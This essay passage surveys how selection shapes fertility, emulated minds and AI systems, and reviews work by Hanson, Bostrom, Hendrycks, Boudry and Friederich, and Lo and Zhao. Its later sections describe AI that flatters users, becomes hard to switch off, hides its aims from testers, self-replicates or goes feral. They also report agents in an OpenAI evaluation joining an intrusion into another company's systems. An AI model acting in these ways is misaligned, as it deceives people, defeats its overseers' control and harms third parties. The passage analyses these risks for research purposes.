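and gives up *bW* in income by having one more. If *b* is a tenth, another child costs £2,000 a year to someone who could earn £20,000 and £10,000 to someone who could earn £100,000. Whether the richer parent minds this loss more depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If losing a tenth of a full-time wage hurts the same at any income, the two effects cancel out and pay makes no difference to family size. If money loses its value more slowly than that, the substitution effect is stronger and better-paid people have fewer children.

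In a fuller version of the theory, where people also choose how long to study and when to have children, the substitution effect matters most for people on low incomes and for single parents, who have less help with childcare. The British results fit this well. The effects were several times as strong in the lowest income group as in the highest, and they reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later.

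The American results fit the theory less well. It predicts stronger selection among parents who are poorer, less educated, unmarried or younger, but Hugh-Jones and Edwards found clear support only for income and marriage. Kong and colleagues suggest instead that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards. People who plan carefully may have fewer early births even if they never earn much. This explanation fits the Icelandic finding that the score still predicted smaller families among women with the same amount of schooling.

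On either explanation, economic success doesn't reliably spread traits through births in modern rich countries. The link could change again. If childcare became very cheap, for instance, parents would need to spend less time looking after children, and high earners might start having larger families. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui used data from people born before 1970, and they note more recent evidence that fertility patterns may be changing.

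### Heritable fertility and the breeder's equation

The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, thought low birth rates could not last. In *The Next Million Years* (1952), he argued that people who used contraception to avoid having children would disappear from the population. People with a strong instinct to become parents would have more descendants, who would tend to share it. Over perhaps hundreds of generations, a type he called *Homo progenitivus* would replace *Homo contracipiens*.

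Animal and plant breeders use a short formula, the breeder's equation, to estimate how fast this sort of change happens:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S*, the selection differential, is the average value of a trait among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for the whole population. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind children inherit. *R* is the resulting change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

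Take family size itself as the trait. The 6,414 women in Beauchamp's wider sample had 2.57 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.63. Women with large families count more often when we count once per child, and for family size the difference this makes is the variance divided by the average:

*S* = 1.63² / 2.57 ≈ 1.03

In other words, the average child had a mother with about 3.6 children. If the heritability of family size were 0.1, then

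*R* = 0.1 × 1.03 ≈ 0.10

and the next generation would have about a tenth of a child more per woman, if nothing else changed. The calculation for men gives almost the same answer.

In the same survey, family size fell from about three children for women born in the early 1930s to about two for women born around 1950. This drop was ten times the predicted genetic increase and took less than a generation.

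A small change can add up if it goes in the same direction every generation. A country with 1.5 children per woman that gained 0.1 each generation would return to 2.1, roughly the number needed to keep a population steady, in six generations, or about 170 years. Jason Collins and Lionel Page make a more careful version of this argument in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). United Nations forecasts assume that fertility in countries that already have small families will settle around a long-term level. In Collins and Page's model, children partly inherit their parents' family size, so fertility tends to rise as people from large families make up a growing share of the population.

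There is good evidence that genes have some influence on family size. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a genetic study of 785,604 Europeans that found 43 places in the genome linked to number of children or childlessness. Selection can also have visible effects when conditions are stable. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes a historical Canadian population in which large families were normal and women's age at first birth fell by about three years over 140 years. Researchers attributed this fall to selection.

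But heritability describes one population in one set of circumstances. In 1850, when few couples had reliable contraception, the genes associated with large families may have affected health or sex drive. The genes that matter today may affect how much people want a baby or how carefully they use contraception. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* reports that women in Britain and the Netherlands who were genetically inclined to have their first child earlier had more children. Selection should therefore have made first births earlier, but they shifted four or five years later over about 50 years. Beauchamp also warns against projecting the American estimates beyond one generation.

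Collins and Page could answer that selection will catch up once these changes stop. That is probably true, and Bostrom makes the same argument about a frozen world. But technology and custom seem unlikely to stay the same for 170 years, let alone for hundreds of generations.

### High-fertility groups and cultural drift

The practice of having large families can spread much faster through religion than through genes. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a Christian group in North America who live communally and oppose birth control. They had about nine children per woman in the mid-20th century, and the group grew even though many members left.

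A group with nine children per woman would more than quadruple each generation if everyone stayed. If half left, it would still grow 2.25-fold, and it would stop growing only if nearly 78% left. At 2.25-fold growth, a group that started at 0.1% of the population would make up half of it after eight to nine generations, or about 240 years, if the rest of the population stayed the same size.

The calculation assumes that the group keeps its customs as it grows, but the Hutterites' own birth rate has fallen a good deal since then, which casts doubt on this. A farming group may run out of affordable land and have to send its children to work elsewhere, where they meet other ways of life. People who leave may also adopt their neighbours' family size. If the parents had many children because of their religion, their descendants outside it might be no more likely than anyone else to do so. If the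 cause was partly genetic, people who left would carry the tendency into the wider population, which would support C. G. Darwin's argument.

In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), the economist Robin Hanson argues that, unless something changes, he expects the main world culture to shrink and insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews to replace it. He thinks cultures used to improve by selection, because there were many of them and those with harmful norms tended to suffer famine or conquest and disappear. Today much of the world shares the values of a single educated elite, and peace and wealth let societies survive bad norms for a long time. Meanwhile, activists and fashions keep changing those norms, and circumstances change faster than before. Hanson therefore thinks that shared values are changing with too little selection to correct them, which he calls "cultural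 drift", and he treats low birth rates as the clearest symptom.

If Hanson is right, norms could change greatly for at least a century or two without anyone planning the change and without the new norms outcompeting the old. Competition would become important again once groups that had kept high birth rates had grown large enough.

The evidence from fertility is the weak point in Hanson's argument. In Becker's theory, people have fewer children because their time has become more valuable. That is a response to prices, and it would happen even in a culture whose values had not drifted. Small families are also harmful only by the standard of leaving descendants, and a couple who wanted two children and had two may have got what they valued. Hanson's claim that a way of life needs some means of replacing its members is stronger. Converts or longer lives could make up for low fertility, but a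 culture with neither would eventually lose out to one that had more children, however much its members liked their way of life.

### Genetic selection and deliberate genetic change

Hugh-Jones and Edwards estimate that selection is lowering the IQ of white Americans by about 0.59 points per generation, though they call the figure a guess. They multiply a genetic change of −0.055 standard deviations by the square root of a heritability of 0.51 to get the change in the trait, then convert the result to IQ points. In the earlier illustration of polygenic screening, choosing among five embryos raises a child's expected IQ by 3.9 points, which is more than selection at this rate would lower the average in six generations.

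For a whole population, the comparison depends on how many parents take part. If 15% of families in each generation chose among five embryos in this way, the gain would roughly cancel the estimated loss. At the present American rate of IVF, the gain would be much smaller than the loss, even if every IVF patient used the test. Gene editing could give a child a chosen variant immediately, even a rare one, but the variant would spread through the population only if many parents chose it or the edited children had unusually large families.

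## Minds that can be copied, in an unregulated market

In modern rich countries, people who earn more don't reliably have more children. But an emulation, a hypothetical software copy of a human brain, could buy copies of itself. A new copy would need a computer to run on, but no childhood or schooling. If copies earned more than their computers cost, somebody would have a reason to make more, and the minds that earned the most would multiply fastest.

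### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if she thought the copy would find life worth living, which might only require wages that cover a minimum standard of living. The copy wouldn't need savings, because a lender could pay for its computer and be repaid from its wages.

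The same reasoning applies to the second copy and the thousandth. Each new lawyer lowers the fee that all of them can charge, and the copying stops only when pay has fallen to the lowest level she would accept for a copy. Most emulated lawyers might refuse to copy themselves at that pay, but a few willing ones would be enough, provided they couldn't agree among themselves to keep pay high. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large share of the profession would be copies of one woman.

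Selection would then act on what emulations value. Hanson expected the most numerous to descend from capable people who would work for very little and still be glad to be alive. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, who would be the most likely to repay their loans. Selection would not favour copying for its own sake, because an emulation that copied itself recklessly would become common for a while and then run short of money. The lineages that lasted would be those that earned the best long-run return on everything they spent, including on leisure, so they would take only the holidays that made them work better.

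In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once technicians had scanned 1,000 people who could compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Most wages would go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists, and might work 12 hours of every day they experienced. Most of the work would be done by short-lived copies that start in the morning, do one task, and retire or end by evening. This would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

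Hanson told Gizmodo what would set the wage for each type of job:

wage = cost of running the computer + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + premium

The premium is the extra amount needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Suppose training a surgeon costs £1 million. If 100,000 copies of that surgeon then go to work, training adds only £10 to the cost of each. Skill would no longer be scarce, so it would no longer earn much. According to a passage from the book quoted by Econlib, employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors.

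How far wages were above subsistence would matter a great deal to the workers. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book of the same name, asks whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence, and says Hanson seems to hint at 50%. An emulation that earned 50% more than its running costs for each hour of work could spend a third of its time on other things. At 1%, it would have about 14 minutes in every 24 hours for everything else, including any sleep.

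### How fast income could fall

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by comparing growth rates. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has done so for most of the past two centuries, partly because of two limits that would not apply to copied minds: people want few children, and children take years to grow up.

Suppose that emulations start out with 1,000 times the income they need to keep running. Output doubles every year, which is far faster than any large economy has ever grown, but the number of copies doubles every month. After *t* months, income per copy as a multiple of subsistence is

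income(*t*) = 1,000 × 2^(*t*/12) / 2^*t*

| Months | Copies, compared with the start | Output, compared with the start | Income per copy, as a multiple of subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.19 | 149 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.41 | 22 |
| 9 | 512 | 1.68 | 3.3 |
| 10.9 | about 1,870 | 1.87 | 1 |

The fall from great wealth to subsistence takes about 11 months. Starting ten times richer would delay it by less than four months. Bostrom concludes that a government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income without limiting the number of copies would soon go bankrupt. Settling space wouldn't help for long either, because even if civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, its resources would grow much more slowly than a population that kept doubling.

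The example unrealistically fixes the growth of output in advance, even though new copies are also new workers. Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. If output kept pace with the number of copies, average income wouldn't fall. But the lawyer's wages still would, because copying would continue as long as a copy earned more than it cost. Growth would lead to more copies and more income for people who owned capital, rather than better pay.

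Both arguments assume that nobody restricts copying and that copies must support themselves. Hanson also assumes that governments regulate markets lightly and that emulations don't organise to keep wages up. He accepts that strong worldwide controls on copying could prevent the fall in wages, but thinks they would require extensive surveillance because people could make copies in secret. In 1994 he expected voters to be hostile to "machine-people" and suggested that politicians tax copies instead of banning them. The arguments therefore show what would probably happen in an unregulated market if emulations existed, but not that governments would leave the market unregulated.

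### Bostrom's two scenarios

People can live a recognisably human life on low wages, as most people in history did. Bostrom worries that competition might then remove what makes such a life worth having, and he describes two ways this could happen.

His first scenario begins with people who upload themselves and make many copies. Neuroscience then advances until engineers can separate a mind's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. An uploaded mind that used to do its own accounts finds it cheaper to rent time on an arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to examine its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploaded minds prefer to keep thinking for themselves, but they are less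 efficient and are gradually outcompeted.

The result could be an enormously rich and intricate society with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom objects that nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans in itself, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship because enjoying them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but that enjoyment may not help an emulation earn a living. The most successful worker might be one that did repetitive tasks without ever stopping, to improve some measure of output in the eighth decimal place.

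Bostrom wants to show that a long record of progress is no guarantee against either outcome, though he predicts neither. He argues that preventing them might take a worldwide authority that could change which kinds of mind prosper.

### Groups of copies that act as one

Carl Shulman thinks the market would also select among groups of minds. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

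Such a group could delete its members without resistance, which would make it more productive. People work much better when they are fresh than when they are tired or bored. A superorganism could save a worker's mind at its best moment, start a new copy for each short job, and delete that copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best pupils. Because each copy would exist so briefly, its loyalties would have little time to change.

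An advantage of that size would be decisive in a market where wages were already at subsistence. If an ordinary emulation earned just enough to rent its computer, a group that got twice as much work out of the same machine could outbid it, and the ordinary emulation could no longer afford to run. Shulman expects similar pressure between countries. A nation that banned such groups might soon fall behind one that allowed them, especially if economies doubled every few weeks.

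The argument depends on some people being willing to be deleted. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Deletion is a slightly different case, as he acknowledges, because the copy in the survey continues from where the original stopped, whereas a deleted worker leaves behind only other copies that don't remember its last few hours. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers sometimes accept death.

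In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that copies would have to give up a lot to maintain shared values. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge this learning into one mind. A group that kept returning to the same saved mind would therefore lose much of its capacity to innovate. Loyalty also tends to be stronger in small units, such as a team, than in large ones, such as a nation. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains Shulman describes, since a copy could agree to the terms of its ending before it started.

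This is a good argument against groups that grow to include a whole civilisation. But Hanson's own alternative also relies on huge numbers of workers who agree to exist for a day or less. He and Shulman disagree about how far these workers' loyalty would extend, but both expect some selection for people who don't much mind ceasing to exist.

### Whether competition would strip minds down

Bostrom's outsourcing scenario depends on abilities working as well separately as they do together, and he concedes that they may not. An arithmetic module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module. Firms often do work in-house because dealing with suppliers has its own costs. Human-sized bundles of abilities might survive for the same reason.

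Hanson goes further and assumes that brains are too complex for anyone to reorganise usefully, beyond a limited set of adjustments. He expects emulations to lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenthood, but not whole human capacities. Bostrom is less confident, because the human mind may be a good design only for a brain made of neurons. If engineers could send vast amounts of data between parts of different minds, other designs might work better. Nobody has removed a working module from one mind and connected it to another, so there is no evidence to settle this. Hanson's view is plausible as long as copying a mind remains much easier than redesigning one.

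Art and play might also survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is a hard-to-fake sign of health because only a healthy bird can carry the burden. Human dancing, joking and poetry may work similarly. If future minds still needed to impress one another, they might keep these habits even if the habits had no other use.

Bostrom gives three replies. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and copies could reproduce without them. Minds may also be able to prove their quality using fewer resources. A bank already trusts an account statement more than an expensive watch as proof of wealth, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Finally, an extravagant display need not be valuable. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth, and future displays might be more like that than like music.

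The point about auditors is most convincing for emulations. An employer who had already hired 10,000 copies of a programmer would learn little from the next copy's wit. Hanson also expects emulations to show off less than people do, partly because others would know them so well. But play could survive for reasons other than display, since a joke that holds a team together or a game that teaches something would still be useful to a mind with nobody to impress.

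Consciousness might be harder to remove than a sense of humour. In *Consciousness and Competition*, a ForeCast interview, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that it may have evolved because it helped brains solve problems. If it is closely tied to having a detailed self-model and tracking one's own mental states, many capable machines might need it too, and competition would then tend to preserve it.

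Carlsmith also gives the case against this. Suppose someone who didn't understand flight built a machine with wings and feathers. It probably wouldn't fly, because the builder would have copied a bird's visible features without knowing which ones mattered. A machine that shared many features with conscious beings might lack consciousness for the same reason. Consciousness might also be only one of several ways to solve the problems brains face, or a by-product that solves none of them.

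An unaltered emulation is a better candidate for consciousness than most machines, since it would reproduce the organisation of a brain that was already conscious. Carlsmith's interviewer imagines surgeons replacing someone's brain with a computer that simulates it. If the patient woke up and described their experience as before, Carlsmith thinks it would be most natural to believe them. He still takes seriously the objection that a simulated brain might not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet.

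The greater danger would come later, as emulations altered themselves to compete. Carlsmith thinks the winners of a very long and intense competition would have to be extremely intelligent and understand the universe well, but might not be conscious. In Bostrom's first scenario, whether consciousness survived would depend largely on whether any single module still kept track of itself as a whole. Even if it did survive, the drudgery of the second scenario could remain.

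### Copies and humans who own capital

Low wages would not make everyone poor. Hanson argued in 1994 that total wealth would rise, so people who had invested in the right things could stop working and still get richer. He recommends owning shares and property instead of relying on a salary. In *The Age of Em*, biological humans can no longer earn wages. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but the amount they own grows quickly.

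An emulation could also live on its savings, and stretch them by running slowly. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, gives an example in *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), his review of Hanson's book. Suppose it costs $100 a year to run an emulation at normal speed, and the emulation has saved $10. At a thousandth of normal speed, its computer would cost 10 cents a year, which a 1% return on its savings would cover indefinitely. It would experience about one week every 20 years.

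Copying undermines this protection, however. An emulation that shared its fortune equally among 1,000 copies would leave each with a thousandth of it. Only emulations that refused to copy themselves would stay rich, and they would become a tiny part of the population. Capital could therefore keep some minds comfortable without changing what the typical mind was like.

Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic agent* for an agent that keeps its consciousness and does worthwhile things for their own sake. He distinguishes two ways such agents could lose a competition. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth kept falling. He considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to agents that cared only about spreading.

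The milder outcome also requires secure property. Bostrom warns that powerful competitors might rob the eudaemonic agents, either in a coup or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Hanson is more hopeful, noting that we rarely kill retired people or steal from them. But if the typical emulation ran at 1,000 times human speed, as Hanson expects, emulations would have to respect property for 10,000 years of their own experience for a human to stay rich for ten calendar years.

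### Whether the lives would be worth living

Hanson thinks most emulations would be glad to exist. They would be poor only in that they earned little more than their running costs. They need not suffer hunger, sickness or dirt, and could spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. Most would also be copies of people who liked hard work, and Hanson argues that productive people tend to be happier. Our lives would seem as strange to our ancestors as the emulations' lives seem to us, and he asks readers to look at this world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it.

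Alexander accepts much of this as a forecast but doesn't think we should welcome it. The society in *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food, but people still consider it a dystopia because they value more than comfort. He admits that his values may be provincial but thinks he is entitled to defend them.

He also thinks Hanson underestimates how much employers would change their workers' minds. Software equivalents of stimulant drugs could keep an emulation focused on its task without damaging a body. An employer who controlled the part of a worker's mind that produces pleasure could make the worker want nothing except the job. Alexander sees little difference between an economy of such workers and a fully automated one in which companies trade only with one another and no person benefits. An employer might not need to alter the worker at all. It could give one emulation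 a holiday every day, make 1,000 copies of it each morning, and delete them after they had worked for 24 hours. The copies would remember a life of leisure but do nothing except work from the time they were made.

Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that stripping a mind down in this way would make it a worse worker. Breaks improve even motivated people's performance. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses, and workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who build good relationships. Hanson adds that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job, was the sort of person an emulation economy would copy. People already admire workaholics, so he sees no reason they wouldn't value similar lives among emulations.

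Hanson is right that a life devoted to work can be a good one. His claim about productivity is less secure, because it is based on human workers, whom employers can't reset. A surgeon needs rest, but a hospital that could start a rested copy for each operation would not need to let the tired one sleep. Wandering thoughts would help with research and management more than with a one-hour task, so some emulations might have rich lives while many more did not. Even if emulations approved of their lives, that wouldn't show the lives were good, since employers would have selected them partly for their willingness to approve.

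### Emulation and AI in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Researchers have produced complete wiring diagrams only for small animals. They mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and in 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that.

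A wiring diagram is also only part of an emulation. It shows which neurons connect, but reveals much less about how strongly they affect each other or how they change as an animal learns. Forty years after the worm's map appeared, researchers still can't reproduce all of the worm's behaviour in software. In 2024 a team used the fly's wiring to build a simple computer model that correctly predicted the roles of some neurons in feeding and grooming. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that human emulation might be feasible by the middle of the century. Meeting that date would now require very rapid progress.

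Hanson's scenario also depends on emulations arriving well before AI can do the same work. He assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations appeared. According to Alexander, Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had come in 20 years, and they typically answered 5–10% of the way to human ability. At a steady pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. Alexander objected that surveys of hundreds of researchers gave much earlier dates. He also pointed out that engineers usually build a technology before they understand its biological equivalent, as with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which did not flap its wings.

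Events since 2016 have favoured Alexander's view. AI systems not copied from brains now draft contracts and write software, while emulation has not got beyond partial models of very small animals. AI will probably be able to do most of the jobs in Hanson's economy before emulations can. It might also speed up neuroscience and so make emulation possible sooner, but emulations would then have to compete with software designed for the work. Hanson expected the age of uploads to end once human-level AI became cheap enough, so if AI comes first, that age may never begin.

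The argument about wages would also apply to AI systems, which are as easy to copy as emulations and need no volunteers. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise as the machines improve. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers AI that could do human work in general. It finds it highly plausible that human wages would eventually fall too low to live on, as land and energy became the main limits on production, though new technology could keep wages up for a time. A wage that just covered an emulation's computer costs would be too low to feed a human.

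Hanson expects emulations to have lives worth living because they would begin as copies of people, with human pleasures and friendships that are hard to remove. His argument applies less easily to an AI system that started from a different design, because it might never have had those pleasures and friendships.

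## Selection among AI systems, and what it does to humans

The traits of AI systems depend on how people build them and on which ones spread.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may come to dominate the development of AI. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may build kind systems, but he expects others to build less kind ones that outcompete them.

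He argues that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection. AI systems will vary, because companies, armies and private users want them for different purposes. They will inherit traits, because developers build new systems from old ones, and even a system trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. Some will be more successful than others, because users drop poor systems and rivals imitate good ones. Something similar has already happened with web browsers. Chrome spread because people liked its features, Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft's replacement for it runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

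Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" when it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, male lions often kill other males' cubs because the mother will then mate again sooner. This requires no malice. A gene for kindness to all cubs would become rarer because its carriers would leave fewer cubs of their own. In the same sense, an AI system that takes over a task and puts a person out of work is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, extends the word to systems that help people build AI that is cleverer and harder for humans to interpret.

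Selection could favour such behaviour in several ways. Suppose a company can choose between an agent told "don't break the law" and one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it will sometimes earn more. Managers who want to cut costs will drop a system that is easy to switch off and keep one that has become part of everything the company does. Users also reward answers they believe to be right, so a system that agrees with their mistakes may do better than one that corrects them.

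Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games against itself and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its makers can't inspect its reasoning in the same way. This loss of transparency is weak evidence of selfishness, because a system can be hard to understand and still do what its users want.

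### AI as a domestic animal

Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but people have long chosen which dogs breed and have usually killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so most dogs are friendly. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, conclude that Lewontin's conditions alone don't predict selfishness. They object that Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes natural selection in a broad sense, which includes breeding, but then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses.

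Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to train, release and withdraw. Engineers also redesign systems in large jumps and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas natural selection usually works through small changes within separate lines of descent.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and armies could breed lethal AI. But in a shorter essay, also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) argues that even fierce competition need not produce AI that turns on its makers. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Governments likewise want weapons that obey them.

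Aviation is a favorable example for this argument because a crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers. An AI system's harm may be hard to notice, or may fall on people who never bought the system. A user who enjoys flattery, for example, won't complain about it. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters", which is a serious limitation if a system behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere. They reply that a system would have to be selfish already to hide its aims from its breeders, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. That is a fair point about natural selection, but they acknowledge that it would be little consolation in a catastrophe.

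Breeders can also get behaviour nobody wanted. Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI still decided which systems to copy, so the agents were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion without the comparison to breeding. A living thing must keep repairing and feeding itself or it dies. Animals have therefore evolved internal warnings of deadly danger, such as the bitter taste that makes them spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen thinks this is where values come from. A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, produces text for people and takes its goals from their requests. It has no body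 to maintain and, on his account, no drive to preserve itself or dominate anyone.

Heylighen's argument is about systems that selection has not yet shaped for survival. If AI systems had to obtain their own computers and electricity, and those that did it best made the most copies of themselves, his theory would lead us to expect them to develop something like a survival drive. Boudry and Friederich also accept this. They compare such systems to a domestic animal that escapes and "goes feral", and agree with Hendrycks that feral AI could be very dangerous.

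In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think AI could evolve much faster than animals because it wouldn't have to wait for lucky mutations. According to Stuff, they argue that a language model could work out what it needed in order to replicate, then find and add the code.

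In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says this is further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), want regulators to have a measurable way of telling when an AI deployment has become able to evolve. Without one, the two sides have little way to test their views.

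Even AI systems outside human control might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems would plan their own successors. Such planning would make a large difference if one system had no rivals. But if many systems competed, each might plan for whatever would help it win, much as competing firms do now, and the overall result could still be one that none of them planned.

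### Lo and Zhao's model

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler guessed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people for their existence. Lo and Zhao, who work on finance at MIT, use a mathematical model to ask when this would be true. They consider competing AI lineages, which are groups of systems that share a design or policy passed from one generation to the next. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It takes three months to a year, so there are 25 to 120 AI generations in one human generation.

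Each running copy of a system is either *aligned* or *self-directed*. An aligned copy uses some of its resources to provide a service to humans, such as public health, while a self-directed copy uses all of its resources to make more copies. Lineages differ in the share of their copies that are aligned, and they pass this share on.

Occasionally a shock, such as a power shortage or a fault in shared software, hits every copy at once. Copies then need help to recover, and people try to help the aligned ones. Five quantities decide what happens:

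- *p* is the probability of a shock in any generation.
- *c* is the cost of alignment, the fraction of its normal growth that an aligned copy gives up.
- *s* is targeting accuracy. After a shock, people help an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*.
- *r* = 2*s* − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities. It is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
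- *h*A/*h*H compares how well the AI can recover by itself (*h*A) with how much human help adds (*h*H).

Alignment slightly slows a lineage's growth in normal times but helps it survive a shock. Suppose a lineage could not recover by itself and people never helped self-directed copies. If all its copies were self-directed, the first shock would wipe it out, however fast it had been growing. It would survive even if only some of its copies were aligned.

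If *f* is the aligned share, a lineage's size in a normal generation is multiplied by an amount proportional to 1 − *fc*. In a shock it is multiplied by an amount proportional to 1 − *s* + *h*A/*h*H + *fr*. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

*p* log(1 − *s* + *h*A/*h*H + *fr*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *fc*)

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the share that selection favours:

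*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*A/*h*H)/*r*

The share is 0 if the formula gives a value below 0, and 1 if it gives a value above 1. The formula applies when *s* is above one half and people give no extra rewards in normal times.

The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are more common and alignment is less of a burden. The next term reduces it because people sometimes help self-directed copies by mistake. The last term reduces it further because a lineage that can recover by itself needs people less.

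Suppose shocks come in 2% of generations, alignment costs 10% of normal growth, and people target their help with 90% accuracy. Then *p* is 0.02, *c* is 0.1, *s* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.8. With no self-recovery,

*f* = 0.2 − 0.1225 = 0.0775

so selection favours a lineage in which about 7.8% of copies are aligned. If the AI's own recovery capacity is 5% of what human help adds, the share falls to about 1.6%. Above about 6.3%, it is zero. The table shows how much depends on accuracy, with *p* and *c* unchanged.

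| Targeting accuracy | Aligned share with no self-recovery | With *h*A/*h*H = 0.05 | With *h*A/*h*H = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why helping humans isn't enough

Alignment spreads among AI lineages only if people treat aligned systems better than others. Helping humans makes them richer and healthier, so they can support more AI, but this support would go to every lineage, including those that had done nothing to earn it. A helpful lineage would bear the whole burden of helping and share the benefit with its competitors. If helping left a fully aligned lineage 5% smaller each AI generation than it would otherwise be, with rare shocks and 50 AI generations to each human one, the lineage would shrink to about 8% of its original size relative to a self-directed rival within a single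 human generation.

They could do this in normal times as well as after shocks. If people also gave aligned copies a reward worth a fraction *B* of normal growth, with the same accuracy, selection would favour full alignment whenever *rB* was at least *c*. In the example, a reward of 12.5% would be enough. This partly supports Boudry and Friederich, since customers reward useful AI every day by paying for it. But people would have to reward systems for benefiting humans in general, and customers may care only about how a system benefits them.

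Human help might also become less important. A lineage could invest in its own recovery instead of in services to humans. Once spending on recovery gave more protection for the same money, selection would favor it entirely over spending on services. Growth in the AI population alone could have the same effect, because if people could restore only a fixed number of systems, each system would get less help as the population grew.

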